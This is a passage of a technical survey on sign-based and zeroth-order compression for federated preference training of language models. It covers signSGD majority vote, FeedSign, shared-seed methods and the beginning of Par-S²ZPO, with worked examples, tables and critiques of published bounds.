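Bernstein and colleagues' theorem for majority vote bounds the average size of the gradient over $T$ rounds:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\|_1\le\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\Big[\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i L_i}\,\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*+\tfrac12\big)+\frac{2}{\sqrt S}\sum_i\zeta_i\Big].$$

The left side adds up the absolute values of the gradient entries. $L_i$ bounds the loss's curvature along weight $i$, and $\zeta_i$ bounds the standard deviation of the noise in entry $i$ for a single example. Using $S$ devices divides the noise term by $\sqrt S$, as averaging full gradients would, and the bound has no error floor.

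A majority vote corrects independent mistakes. If each device sends the wrong sign with probability 0.4, a vote of three is wrong 35% of the time and a vote of 101 about 2% of the time. This works only if each device is right more often than not, which the theorem guarantees by assuming that the noise is symmetric with a single peak. Bernstein and colleagues show how the vote can fail without that assumption, using a gradient entry that is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its mean is 4.1, so the correct sign is positive, but one device sends a negative sign 90% of the time and a vote of three is negative 97% of the time. If each device averages the gradient over a batch of 20 examples before taking the sign, it sends the correct sign 88% of the time.

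The theorem also requires each device to process $T$ examples per round. Over 1,000 rounds, each device would compute a million gradients, whereas the devices in Jiang's DPO tests held 120 preference pairs each. A follow-up paper, *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), proved convergence with one example per step, but only for a single machine. Its theorem for many machines still needs the large batches.

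The signSGD bound's most restrictive assumption for federated learning is that all devices estimate the same gradient. The bound therefore has no equivalent of the $\kappa^2$ term in Jiang's bound for federated DPO, which measures how much the devices' gradients differ.

When that assumption is reasonable, the method works well. Bernstein and colleagues' original experiments used a version with momentum, in which each machine sends the sign of a running average of its gradients. On ImageNet image classification, it roughly matched Adam and ended about 2% below well-tuned ordinary gradient descent. In the follow-up, majority vote finished ImageNet training about 25% sooner than full-precision training on 7 to 15 machines, with slightly lower test accuracy. On a language-modelling task, it completed each pass through the data about three times faster than Adam but learned less per pass, so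 the two were about level after two hours. Those machines had connections of up to 10 Gbit/s, a thousand times faster than the phone connection assumed here, so the method should save more time on phones.

Bernstein and colleagues also showed that the vote tolerates adversarial machines. If a fraction $\alpha<1/2$ of the machines invert their signs, the noise term in the bound grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\alpha)$. This factor is 7 when 3 of 7 machines invert their signs, and the network still learned in the experiment with that many inverted.

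That result has a drawback for preference training. Swapping the two answers in a pair flips every sign in its DPO gradient, so a user with the opposite preference sends the same bits as such a saboteur, and the vote overrules both.

### Devices with different data

Suppose three devices have gradients of +0.2, +0.2 and −1.0 for one weight. Gradient descent on the mean, −0.2, would increase the weight. SignSGD with majority vote would decrease it, because two of the three signs are positive.

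More data or a smaller step would not help, because these gradients contain no noise. The three gradients above arise at $\theta=0$ if the devices' losses are $\frac12(\theta-a)^2$ with $a=-0.2$, $-0.2$ and $1.0$. The average loss has its minimum of 0.16 at $\theta=0.2$, but majority vote moves to $\theta=-0.2$, where the average loss is 0.24, and stays within one step of it. In effect, the vote finds the median of the three optima, while gradient descent finds their mean. Some developers might prefer the median as a compromise between users, but it does not minimise the average loss, which is the objective of federated DPO.

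*Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2020) measured how signSGD's accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits falls when each device holds fewer of the ten digits. With 31 simulated devices, signSGD reached 90.5% accuracy when each device held four digits and 70.0% when each held two. It essentially failed when each held only one.

In networks with several layers of servers, the majority of group votes can differ from the majority of device votes. If nine devices in three groups vote (+, +, −), (+, +, −) and (−, −, −), and each group sends only its majority to a central server, the server receives two pluses and one minus, although five of the nine devices voted minus. Kazemi, Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Federated Learning with SignSGD*, develop a version for such networks because the existing theory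 does not directly apply to them.

### Random signs

Jin and colleagues' repair is to make each sign random, with odds that depend on the size of the gradient. A device with gradient entry $g$ sends

$$+1\ \text{with probability}\ \frac{b+g}{2b},\qquad -1\ \text{with probability}\ \frac{b-g}{2b},$$

where the scale $b$ must be at least as large as the largest entry on any device. The expected value of the bit is $g/b$, so the gradient's size survives on average although each message is still one bit. Adding uniform random noise between $-b$ and $b$ before taking the sign has the same effect.

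With $b=1$, the first two devices in the example each send a plus with probability 0.6, and the third always sends a minus. The expected sum of the signs is $0.2+0.2-1.0=-0.6$, which has the correct sign. The vote is still wrong whenever the first two devices both send a plus, which happens with probability $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. The repair therefore reduces the error rate from 100% to 36%, and the weight moves in the right direction on average, though slowly.

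A larger group votes wrongly less often. With 33 devices in the same proportions, the vote is wrong only 7% of the time, whereas a vote on plain signs would always be wrong. Jin and colleagues' convergence bound likewise has an error floor that shrinks towards zero as devices join.

The scale is hard to choose because no device knows the largest entry on the others. Too large a scale makes the vote nearly random, and at $b=10$ the three-device vote is wrong 48.5% of the time. Too small a scale turns the largest entries back into plain signs. Jin and colleagues also prove convergence without a floor for a scale that grows with the planned number of rounds, but that bound shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

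In the test with two digits per device, random signs reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 70.0% for plain signs. The 92.3% result uses the ideal scale for every weight in every round, which a real federation could not compute without extra messages. Jin and colleagues also tried one fixed scale for all weights, which gave higher test accuracy than both signSGD and FedAvg for the same amount of traffic, especially when little traffic was allowed.

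Devices can also take several local training steps before they send noisy signs. Tang, Wang and Chang (2024) proved that this method, *z-SignFedAvg*, converges at the same rate as training without compression when the noise is uniform. Noise can also hide which answer a user preferred, and Gaussian noise of the right size gives a formal privacy guarantee. POPri and PrivDPO aim for the same kind of guarantee.

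### Error feedback

Instead of adding noise, a device can use error feedback, which adds what each message left out to the next one. The device adds its stored error to the new gradient, then sends the signs of the result and the average absolute value of its entries. It stores the difference between the result and the message for the next round.

Take a device whose gradient is $(1.0,\,0.2)$ in every round.

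| Round | Gradient plus stored error | Message | New stored error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, −0.4) |
| 2 | (1.4, −0.2) | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 3 | (1.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.2) | (0.4, −0.4) |

Rounds 2 and 3 then repeat. Their messages add up to $(2.0,\,0.4)$, exactly twice the gradient, so nothing is lost over time. With plain signs, both weights would move equally far in every round.

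The extra number adds almost nothing to the upload, but the server must now average scaled signs instead of counting votes. The average takes more than one bit per weight, so the download returns to full size unless the server runs its own error feedback. Each device must also store its error, which takes as much space as the trainable weights, or 80 MB for the adapter. If a phone takes part once every hundred rounds, its stored error comes from a model that is a hundred rounds out of date. Jin and colleagues therefore designed their method to store no error on the device, and in their error-feedback variant the server stores what the vote discarded.

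### Weighted votes

Equal votes are also wasteful when some devices are more reliable than others. A laptop can average over many examples, while a sensor may manage only a few. Park, Poor and Lee (2024), in *SignSGD with Federated Voting*, treat each device's sign as a noisy copy of the true one. If a device is wrong with probability $p$, the best weight for its vote is

$$\log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

A device that is wrong 10% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is wrong 40% of the time gets 0.41, so the more reliable device can outvote five of the less reliable ones. The server cannot observe a device's error rate $p$, so it estimates $p$ from how often the device's signs differ from the weighted vote. In tests on three image sets, weighted voting converged faster than equal votes, especially when batch sizes varied.

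The derivation assumes that all devices draw on the same kind of data. If users disagree, the server would treat their disagreement as error. In the three-device example, the device with gradient −1.0 is the one whose vote matters most, but it keeps losing and so loses weight. A device that disagrees with the result more than half of the time even gets a negative weight, which reverses its votes. Jin and colleagues use a similar credit system against malicious devices, but with a minimum weight of zero, which would ignore a consistent minority's votes rather than reverse them.

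### FedSMU: signs of weight changes

Devices can train locally first and then send the sign of each weight's total change. *FedSMU* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a version of Lion, an optimizer that already uses signs, and splits the optimizer's work between the devices and the server. The paper proves convergence for general non-convex losses, the kind neural networks have. On image and text benchmarks, it reports up to ten times less traffic and better results than other methods for compression or heterogeneous data.

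Lu and colleagues argue that equal magnitudes are a remedy for heterogeneous data, because no device can pull the shared model far towards its own data. But losing the magnitudes can also do harm, as in the three-device example. A large update may come from a device with unusual data that would harm the model for everyone else, or from a device that the model serves badly. The server cannot tell these cases apart from the signs alone. Limiting outliers suits training on image labels, where the goal is usually accuracy on common test data, but in training on preferences, a badly served user may be the person whom further training should help.

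### Muon and the limits of error feedback

Muon, a recent optimizer, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It takes the running average of the gradient and makes the update equally strong in all of the matrix's principal directions. *Sign compression for Muon* (Smirnova and Kravatskiy, 2026) tests where a device should take signs. SignMuon takes them after this equalizing step, MuonUSign before it, and MuonSign both before and after. In SignMuon, each device performs the equalizing step and the server takes a majority vote.

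The federated test trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 11 devices for 2,000 rounds, using five random seeds. Versions labeled "EF21" use a newer form of error feedback. The upload column shows the bits per round multiplied by the number of rounds needed to reach 80% accuracy.

| Method | Bits per weight, up / down | Rounds to 80% | Upload to 80%, bits per weight | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
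| Muon | 32 / 32 | 260 | 8,320 | 86.0% |
| SignMuon | 1.09 / 1.09 | 540 | 589 | 85.7% |
| EF21-SignMuon | 1.09 / 32 | 640 | 698 | 84.7% |
| MuonUSign | 1.09 / 32 | 500 | 545 | 84.6% |
| EF21-MuonSign | 1.09 / 1.09 | 980 | 1,068 | 84.0% |
| EF21-MuonUSign | 1.09 / 32 | 900 | 981 | 83.6% |
| MuonSign | 1.09 / 1.09 | 860 | 937 | 82.9% |
| Gradient descent | 32 / 32 | 1,240 | 39,680 | 81.7% |
| signSGD | 1.09 / 1.09 | 1,140 | 1,243 | 81.4% |

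signSGD performed almost as well as ordinary gradient descent in this test. SignMuon ended at nearly the same accuracy as Muon but took about twice as many rounds to reach 80%. The extra rounds shrink the reduction in communication from 29-fold per round to 14-fold overall, and each device has to compute twice as many gradients, which uses more battery. The devices all held similar data, so the test doesn't show how well SignMuon works when data differ between devices.

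The theory gives almost the opposite ranking. Smirnova and Kravatskiy constructed small gradient matrices (4 by 4 for SignMuon, 5 by 5 for the other two) on which each method without error feedback increases the loss at every step. For every choice of step size and momentum, there is also a smooth loss on which EF21-SignMuon, the version with error feedback, diverges. The output of Muon's matrix step can jump between rounds however small the training steps are, so the device's running correction may never catch up with it. The gradient changes little when the steps are small, so error feedback on the gradient works, and EF21-MuonUSign and EF21-MuonSign converge at the same rate as uncompressed Muon, up to a constant.

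Yet both finished about two points below SignMuon. Smirnova and Kravatskiy never saw the harmful directions that their constructions produce on random test problems, so the constructions probably describe rare cases. In a language-modelling run on 611 million tokens, SignMuon reached a loss of 3.288, compared with 3.279 for Muon and 3.405 for signSGD. That run had a single client, so it tested the compression but not the majority vote.

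EF21-MuonSign keeps one model on the server and broadcasts an approximation of it. The theorem covers the server's model, but in the same run that model ended at a loss of 5.52, while the broadcast approximation reached 3.32.

### Signs of DPO gradients

No published work appears to test sign-compressed gradients on preference data. The nearest work, *PocketRL* (2026), compresses gradients to fit reinforcement learning for a 7-billion-parameter model onto one graphics card, but it uses low-rank projection instead of signs and trains with verifiable rewards instead of preferences. Any prediction of how sign compression affects DPO therefore has to come from the formula.

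In the DPO gradient for a single pair, the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ multiplies every entry and is always positive, so it does not change any signs. Ordinary DPO gives an incorrectly ranked pair with margin −3 about 20 times the weight of a correctly ranked pair with margin 3, but after sign compression they count equally.

This reproduces the three-device failure without unusual assumptions. Suppose two nearly satisfied users each have a pair with margin 3 that pushes a weight in one direction, and a dissatisfied user has a pair with margin −3 that pushes it in the other. If the pairs are otherwise alike, the gradients are proportional to +0.05, +0.05 and −0.95. The average strongly favours the dissatisfied user, but the majority vote favours the other two. This should happen more often as training proceeds, because more users will be nearly satisfied and each will still have a full vote.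 With random signs at scale 1, the vote in this example would be wrong 29% of the time.

A device with many pairs averages their gradients before taking signs, so its badly ordered pairs still dominate its vote. But the majority vote doesn't give more weight to devices with larger gradients.

Using only signs also weakens the mechanism that keeps the policy near the reference. In ordinary DPO, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, so the updates get smaller. With signSGD, devices that agree keep moving the policy by the full step size. For example, suppose a single shared weight equals the margin, with step sizes set so that both methods first raise it by 0.1. After 100 rounds, the margin is about 2.9 with gradient descent and 10 with signSGD. Adam also rescales shrinking gradients, so ordinary DPO training has some of this problem, and developers can limit it by reducing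 the step size or stopping early. But in central training, Adam rescales after averaging over all users' pairs, which preserves their relative weights. Majority vote discards the magnitudes on each device before the server combines the signs.

One advantage of equal votes is that a user who labels a pair by mistake still gets only one vote per parameter. This matters because DPO gives nearly full weight to pairs with strongly negative margins, which may be accidental taps rather than real preferences.

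If the aim is to help dissatisfied users, a small change would recover much of the information that signs discard. Each device could send the average of $\sigma(-m)$ over its pairs as one extra 16-bit number, and the server could weight the device's votes by it. In the example, the weights would be 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95, so the dissatisfied user's vote would outweigh the other two. This adds only two bytes to a 5 MB upload, but it reveals to the server how well the model suits each user, and a device could gain influence by falsely reporting a high average every round. Bernstein and colleagues suggest a more cautious variant in their original paper, in which a device abstains when a sign is uncertain. For DPO, a device could abstain once all its pairs had large positive margins, and skip the upload.

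## FeedSign, which sends one bit per training step

SignSGD with majority vote sends one bit for every trained weight, so its messages still grow with the model. FeedSign, from Cai and colleagues, needs one bit for all the weights together. In each step, the devices vote on a single question: whether to move the model forwards or backwards along a random perturbation. As in MeZO, they generate the perturbation from a short seed, so nobody has to send it. One step runs as follows:

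1. The server announces a seed, and every device generates the same perturbation $z$ from it. In the experiments the seed was simply the step number.
2. Device $k$ measures the loss on a small batch of its own data at $\theta+\epsilon z$ and at $\theta-\epsilon z$. The difference divided by $2\epsilon$ is the slope $\rho_k$.
3. The device sends the sign of $\rho_k$. A minus means that moving along $z$ lowers its loss.
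4. The server returns the sign that most devices sent.
5. Every device makes the same update, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\text{sign}\big(\sum_k\text{sign}(\rho_k)\big)\,z$.

For example, take a model with two weights, currently at $(1,1)$, with $z=(0.5,-1)$ and $\epsilon=\eta=0.1$. Five devices measure these losses:

| Device | Loss at $\theta+\epsilon z$ | Loss at $\theta-\epsilon z$ | Slope | Vote |
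|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 3.30 | −3.0 | − |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.04 | −0.4 | − |
| 3 | 1.52 | 1.48 | +0.2 | + |
| 4 | 2.39 | 2.61 | −1.1 | − |
| 5 | 1.09 | 0.91 | +0.9 | + |

The majority sign is negative, three to two, so all five devices move to $(1.05,\,0.90)$. Averaging the slopes would give −0.68 and a shorter step in the same direction, to $(1.034,\,0.932)$.

Cai and colleagues compare FeedSign with a method that uses averaging. In that method, each device tests its own perturbation and sends the slope and the seed, at 32 bits each. Of the 63 bits FeedSign saves, 32 come from sharing the seed and 31 from reducing the slope to a sign.

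### Why a random direction can work

In a space with millions of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a step along it makes little progress. The step also moves the model a long way in directions unrelated to the task, which raises the loss wherever it curves upwards. For a step $\eta z$ with Gaussian $z$, the expected rise is $\frac12\eta^2\,\text{tr}(H)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's curvatures. Its trace $\text{tr}(H)$ adds up the curvature in all $d$ directions. If every direction had the maximum curvature $L$, the trace would be $dL$, and the step size would have to shrink as the model grew.

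Malladi and colleagues assume instead that, near the current weights, the trace is at most $rL$. The number $r$, called the local effective rank, may be far smaller than $d$. If 100 directions have curvature $L$ and the rest are flat, $r$ is 100 for a model of any size. For an adapter with 40 million parameters, the rise is then 400,000 times smaller than in the worst case.

The assumption is plausible for pretrained models, which already do much of what a new task requires. In Malladi and colleagues' preliminary tests, MeZO worked only with prompts that made the new task resemble pretraining. A model with random initial weights lacks this advantage, so *Warming Up for Zeroth-Order Federated Pre-Training with Low Resource Clients* (2025) uses zeroth-order updates only in a second stage of training, which devices too small for ordinary training can join.

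### The convergence theorem

With this assumption, Cai and colleagues show that one step of FeedSign satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1})]\le\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)-0.80\,\eta\,(1-2p)\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\|+\tfrac12\eta^2Lr,$$

where $p$ bounds the probability that the chosen sign is wrong, and 0.80 stands for $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The middle term is the progress along the gradient, which disappears if the vote is no better than a coin toss. The theorem therefore requires $p<1/2$. It also uses the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, with constant $\mu$, which FedRLHF's theorem needed too. After $T$ steps,

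$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_T)]-\mathcal{L}^*\le(1-A)^T\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*\big)+\frac{C}{A},\qquad A=1.60\,\mu\eta^2(1-2p),\quad C=\tfrac12\eta^2Lr.$$

The first term shrinks exponentially, as in gradient descent under the same condition. But the number of steps needed is proportional to $1/A$ (the paper prints $A$), and $A$ can be tiny.

Cai and colleagues also write that a small enough step size suppresses the error floor $C/A$. But the floor in their formula does not depend on the step size, because $\eta^2$ cancels and leaves $Lr/(3.2\,\mu(1-2p))$. The fault is probably in the proof. The one-step inequality guarantees progress as long as the gradient norm exceeds $0.63\,\eta Lr/(1-2p)$, which shrinks with the step size. The proof loses this dependence when it replaces $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|$ with the smaller quantity $\eta\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2$.

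Cai and colleagues measured how often the signs are wrong while training OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, to classify the sentiment of sentences. They tried 40 random directions at several points in training and computed the slope along each one on 10,000 batches of 64 examples. In the worst case, a single batch gave the wrong sign 49.68% of the time. If every device had that error rate, a vote of five devices would be wrong 49.4% of the time, and a vote of 1,000 would be wrong 42% of the time.

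If every vote had an error rate of 49.68%, $1-2p$ would be 0.0064 and training would be 156 times slower than with perfect signs. Real training is faster because errors are most common where the slope is close to zero and a wrong step does little harm. The worst case had a slope of only −0.33. The theorem does not account for this because it applies the highest error rate to every step.

### Devices that disagree

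The error floor of the 64-bit method grows with the differences between devices. FeedSign's formula has no term for these differences because Cai and colleagues assume $p<1/2$. Their conclusion that FeedSign is robust to heterogeneous data therefore depends on this assumption, which they justify by drawing each batch at random from all devices' pooled data. A real device uses only its own data, and if its loss slopes the opposite way from the average, larger batches make its vote more likely to be wrong.

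The vote can then fail as it does in signSGD. Suppose device 5 in the example had a slope of +9 instead of +0.9, which the assumption excludes. The devices would still vote three to two for a step along $z$, even though it would raise the average loss.

Random directions make such failures less common. If three devices have perpendicular gradients, their votes on a random direction are independent, and the majority agrees with any given device 75% of the time, so each device's loss falls on average. Systematic failures come from gradients that point in opposite directions, such as those of users with opposite preferences.

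Cai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) concede in *Three Birds, One Stone*, a follow-up on wireless networks, that an error rate below one half is hard to justify in theory. Their bound on the vote's error assumes that all devices have the same kind of data, and even then it is too loose to be useful. For five devices with the 49.6% error rate they use in their calculations and no radio noise, the bound guarantees only that the vote is wrong at most 99.97% of the time, when the exact figure is about 49%.

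The FeedSign experiments test a milder kind of heterogeneity than differences in user preferences. Cai and colleagues split labelled examples unevenly among five devices, so that one might have mostly positive sentences and another mostly negative ones, but the correct label for any given sentence was the same on every device. With OPT-125M, FeedSign beat the 64-bit method on five of seven tasks and tied on two, with an average lead of 1.3 points. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 52.8%, no better than the untrained model's 53.0%.

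In an image-classification test with 25 devices, they also multiplied each slope by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, to imitate stronger heterogeneity. This reverses the sign 16% of the time and otherwise changes only the size of the slope, which FeedSign ignores. A majority vote corrects this kind of independent noise well, so FeedSign's lead in this test is little evidence of how it would handle users who consistently disagree.

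### Accuracy on language tasks

The main experiment trained OPT-13B on 11 supervised tasks with five simulated devices. The table shows accuracy for the classification and multiple-choice tasks. For the last two tasks, in which the model writes its answer, it shows F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer. The gradient results come from Malladi and colleagues' centralized training with Adam.

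| Task | Untrained | Gradient training | 64-bit method | FeedSign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 58.8 | 92.0 | 85.9 | 87.3 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 59.6 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 61.0 |
| Entailment (CB) | 46.4 | 83.9 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 59.0 | 77.1 | 65.4 | 66.6 |
| Pronouns (WSC) | 38.5 | 63.5 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| Word meanings (WIC) | 55.0 | 70.1 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 46.9 | 71.1 | 56.1 | 57.4 |
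| Cause and effect (COPA) | 80.0 | 79.0 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Missing names (ReCoRD) | 81.2 | 74.1 | 80.4 | 81.3 |
| Answers from a passage (SQuAD) | 46.2 | 84.9 | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| Reasoning over a passage (DROP) | 14.6 | 31.3 | 28.9 | 28.4 |
| Average | 53.3 | 72.5 | 64.9 | 66.1 |

FeedSign's average improvement was two-thirds that of gradient training, and it ended 6.4 points behind. (The paper's text gives 6.1, but its table gives 6.4.) Gradient training made the model worse on COPA and ReCoRD, which narrowed the average gap. On the other nine tasks the gap averaged 9.6 points, and FeedSign hardly improved the model on RTE and WIC.

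The single bit accounts for only part of the gap. Centralized MeZO, which uses full slopes, was about 3 points behind gradient training. MeZO also took five times as many steps as FeedSign, because Cai and colleagues gave each method the same total number of perturbation tests and FeedSign used five per step.

FeedSign beat the 64-bit method on 9 of the 11 tasks, even though it discards information. Cai and colleagues suggest that its noisier updates prevent overfitting. Another possible reason is that FeedSign's step size was 50 times larger, so it moved the model further whenever the average slope was smaller than 50.

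Results with a smaller model, RoBERTa-large, fit the overfitting explanation. With 16 training examples per class, FeedSign scored an average of 2.8 points higher than the 64-bit method. With 512 per class, where overfitting matters less, it scored lower on all six tasks, by an average of 1.3 points. The wireless follow-up tuned the step size separately for signs and for full slopes, and full slopes did better on SQuAD by more than one standard deviation. Reducing the slope to a sign therefore probably lowers accuracy slightly when there is plenty of data.

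None of these tests used preference data, and Cai and colleagues did not measure how FeedSign affects alignment quality. A device could use the DPO loss in step 2, and ComPO and CA-ZODPO train on preference pairs without backpropagation.

### Dishonest devices

A dishonest device can do damage in FeedSign only by sending the wrong sign, while in the 64-bit method it can also send an enormous number. Cai and colleagues made one of five devices dishonest and repeated the 11 tasks with OPT-125M. The attacker always reversed its sign in FeedSign and sent a random number in the 64-bit method. FeedSign scored higher on ten tasks, by 7 points on SQuAD and 2.2 points on average over all 11. The difference was far larger in image classification with 100 categories, where FeedSign reached 40.8% accuracy and the 64-bit method 10.9%. However, the server in the 64-bit method averaged whatever it received,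 and limiting the size of the slopes might have prevented much of this damage.

With 25 devices, FeedSign trained well when one or two were attackers, but three attackers (only 12% of the devices) harmed its convergence. By contrast, signSGD still learned when three of seven machines inverted their signs.

In theory, this attack should have a milder effect. If honest devices are wrong with probability $q$ and a fraction $b$ of all devices reverse their votes, a randomly chosen vote is wrong with probability $q+b-2qb$. For $q=0.49$ and $b=0.12$ this is 0.492, so training should slow by about a quarter but still succeed. The paper states the formula as $q+b-qb$, which gives 0.551 and would mean training fails, but its derivation leads to $q+b-2qb$.

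An attacker with enough data to work out the true sign would be more dangerous, because it could always send the opposite. In the noisiest direction that Cai and colleagues measured, honest votes favour the right sign by only 50.32% to 49.68%, so such attackers could cancel the majority if they made up 0.64% of the devices.

### What one bit saves in practice

As with MeZO, anyone with the original model and the seeds can rebuild the trained model from a short record, which for FeedSign is the list of winning votes. At one bit per step, the record of 10,000 steps takes up 1,250 bytes, although Cai and colleagues put it at under 200. Compression would hardly shrink it, since the votes are close to random. The record is still about 19 million times smaller than the 24 GB needed for a second copy of OPT-13B.

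FeedSign also solves the problem signSGD has with phones that disconnect and rejoin. A phone that missed 1,000 steps can catch up by downloading 125 bytes and regenerating 1,000 perturbations, with no training data or forward passes. This works only if every device's random number generator and arithmetic give identical results. Otherwise the copies of the model slowly diverge, and the server may not detect it because it need not store the model.

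The server can rebuild any model that started from public weights, because it has the seeds and the votes. This limits the advantage that Cai and colleagues see in never sending it the model. If a vote is based on a single DPO pair and the server has both answers, the vote can also reveal which one the user chose, as the full gradient can.

To protect privacy, FeedSign proposes that the server choose the direction at random, with odds that favour the majority. At a privacy parameter of 1 (lower is more private), the server would follow a three-to-two majority only 62% of the time. The privacy proof covers a single step, but the privacy loss adds up over thousands of steps.

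On an ordinary internet connection, FeedSign's data saving over the 64-bit method is much smaller than 64-fold, because each message travels in a packet with about 40 bytes of addresses and other overhead. A one-bit vote takes about 41 bytes, and a 64-bit message takes about 48 bytes. Both are negligible compared with a 5 MB signSGD upload. Delay is a bigger problem, because the devices must exchange messages after every step and wait for the slowest participant.

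FeedSign's memory use is low only compared with ordinary backpropagation. With OPT-1.3B and one MultiRC example at a time, FeedSign needed 4.0 GB on top of the model, while backpropagation needed 46.6 GB. Song and Tang's memory-efficient backpropagation on an iPhone needed at most about 1 GB, though it used adapters and shorter texts.

### Other methods with shared seeds

FedKSeed, introduced in *Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models*, uses a fixed pool of seeds and keeps communication below 18 KB. Steps along the same perturbation add up, so one total per seed describes any number of steps. With 4,096 seeds and 32-bit totals, the totals take up 16 KB. FedKSeed, unlike FeedSign, lets a device take many steps before it contacts the server. However, the model can move only in combinations of the directions generated by the seeds in the pool.

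*ZorBA* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) also uses a pool of seeds, but each device perturbs and updates only some of the model's layers. The server assigns layers to each device according to the device's memory. The experiments simulated 50 devices with unevenly split data. The table shows what it took to train OPT-1.3B to 80% accuracy in classifying news articles.

| Method | Training | Rounds | Memory per device | Numbers exchanged per device |
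|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedIT | Backpropagation | 23 | 28.6 GB | 60 billion |
| FedZO | Zeroth-order, full-size updates | 79 | 23.8 GB | 206 billion |
| DeComFL | Zeroth-order, shared seed | 68 | 23.8 GB | 1,800 |
| ZorBA | Zeroth-order, shared seeds, some layers | 61 | 10.8 GB | 1,600 |

ZorBA took two to three times as many rounds as backpropagation across all six combinations of model and data set. The saving in traffic in the table is exaggerated, because the FedIT figure corresponds to sending the whole model in both directions every round, and an adapter would be far smaller. Zeroth-order training of all layers reduced memory use by only 17%. Meng and colleagues count the stored activations of every active layer, but a program that runs one forward pass at a time could discard them. Even ZorBA's 10.8 GB is more than the 8 GB of memory in the iPhone that Song and Tang used.

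The wireless follow-up to FeedSign saves radio capacity as well as bits. All devices transmit at once on the same frequency, and the server reads the total from the combined signal, so adding devices takes no extra time. Cai and colleagues estimate that a device needs about 250 MB to train OPT-125M this way, compared with 956 MB for Adam. With strong radio noise and a privacy requirement, training failed completely with full slopes but still worked with signs. Slopes vary so widely that the system must transmit them at low power to hide the largest ones, whereas all signs have the same size.

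All these methods train slowly, and one possible cause follows from the low-rank argument. If the loss curves sharply in only a few directions, random perturbations that favor no direction are mostly wasted on the others. *Converge Faster, Talk Less* (2025) uses curvature estimates to choose better perturbations and still exchanges only single numbers. It reports up to 90 million times less traffic than gradient-based methods, and puts FedAvg's traffic for tuning OPT-1.3B at 1 to 5 TB per device.

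Two other methods keep the shared seeds but return to exact gradients. In *Ferret*, devices train with backpropagation and then describe the change in the model by its components along shared random directions. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the high variance of zeroth-order estimates slows training. In their method, *FedKRSO*, devices add a product $BP$ to each weight matrix, as LoRA does, but generate $P$ from a shared seed and train only $B$. All devices have the same $P$ for a given seed, so averaging the $B$ matrices gives exactly the average of the products, without the error that arises when a server averages ordinary LoRA factors. *FedKRSO* requires devices to upload matrices instead of single numbers, and it needs a loss that the device can differentiate.

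## The Par-S²ZPO algorithm and its convergence bound

FeedSign and the other shared-seed methods need a loss that each device can compute, and no such loss exists when the only feedback is a person's choice between two attempts at a task. *Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and Ying, 2026) introduces Par-S²ZPO (partitioned, sign-based stochastic zeroth-order policy optimization) for this case. Each device makes a small random change to its own share of the weights, collects people's judgments of whether the model has improved, and sends back one bit. Zhang and Ying had already developed a single-machine version in two stages.

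### ZPG: from choices to a gradient

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, started with an algorithm called ZPG. It applies to tasks of $H$ steps, in which each attempt has a score between 0 and $H$. The scores reflect what people want, but they are hidden, and people only compare attempts. The value $V(\theta)$ is the average score of a policy with weights $\theta$, and training tries to maximise it. One round of ZPG has five steps:

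1. Draw a random direction $v$ of length 1 and form a perturbed policy with weights $\theta+\mu v$, where $\mu$ is a small distance.
2. Run both policies $N$ times, which gives $N$ pairs of attempts.
3. Show each pair to $M$ people and record the share $p$ who prefer the perturbed policy's attempt.
4. Convert each share into a score difference with the inverse of the link function, $\sigma^{-1}(p)$, and average the results.
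5. Multiply the average by $\frac{d}{\mu}v$, where $d$ is the number of weights, and take a step along the result.

With suitable settings, the expected squared length of the gradient after $T$ rounds is of order

$$d\,\Big(\frac HT+d\,\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}}+H\,\sqrt{\frac dN}\Big).$$

All three terms vanish with enough rounds, judges and pairs, but the guarantee requires an extreme number of human judgments. The number needed to bring the squared length down to $\epsilon$ grows as $d^8H^3/\epsilon^5$, so doubling the number of weights multiplies it by 256. In Zhang and Ying's main test, on a grid of 25 squares, ZPG used 1,000 pairs and 1,000 simulated judges per pair, or a million judgments for each update.

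Step 4 also requires the right link function. Suppose 70% of the judges prefer the perturbed policy's attempt. The score difference is $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$ under the Bradley-Terry model, but 20 if the true link function is the straight line $0.5+0.01x$. Nobody knows the exact link function of real people, but the perturbed policy's attempt scores higher under both formulas.

### Sign-SZPO: keeping only the sign

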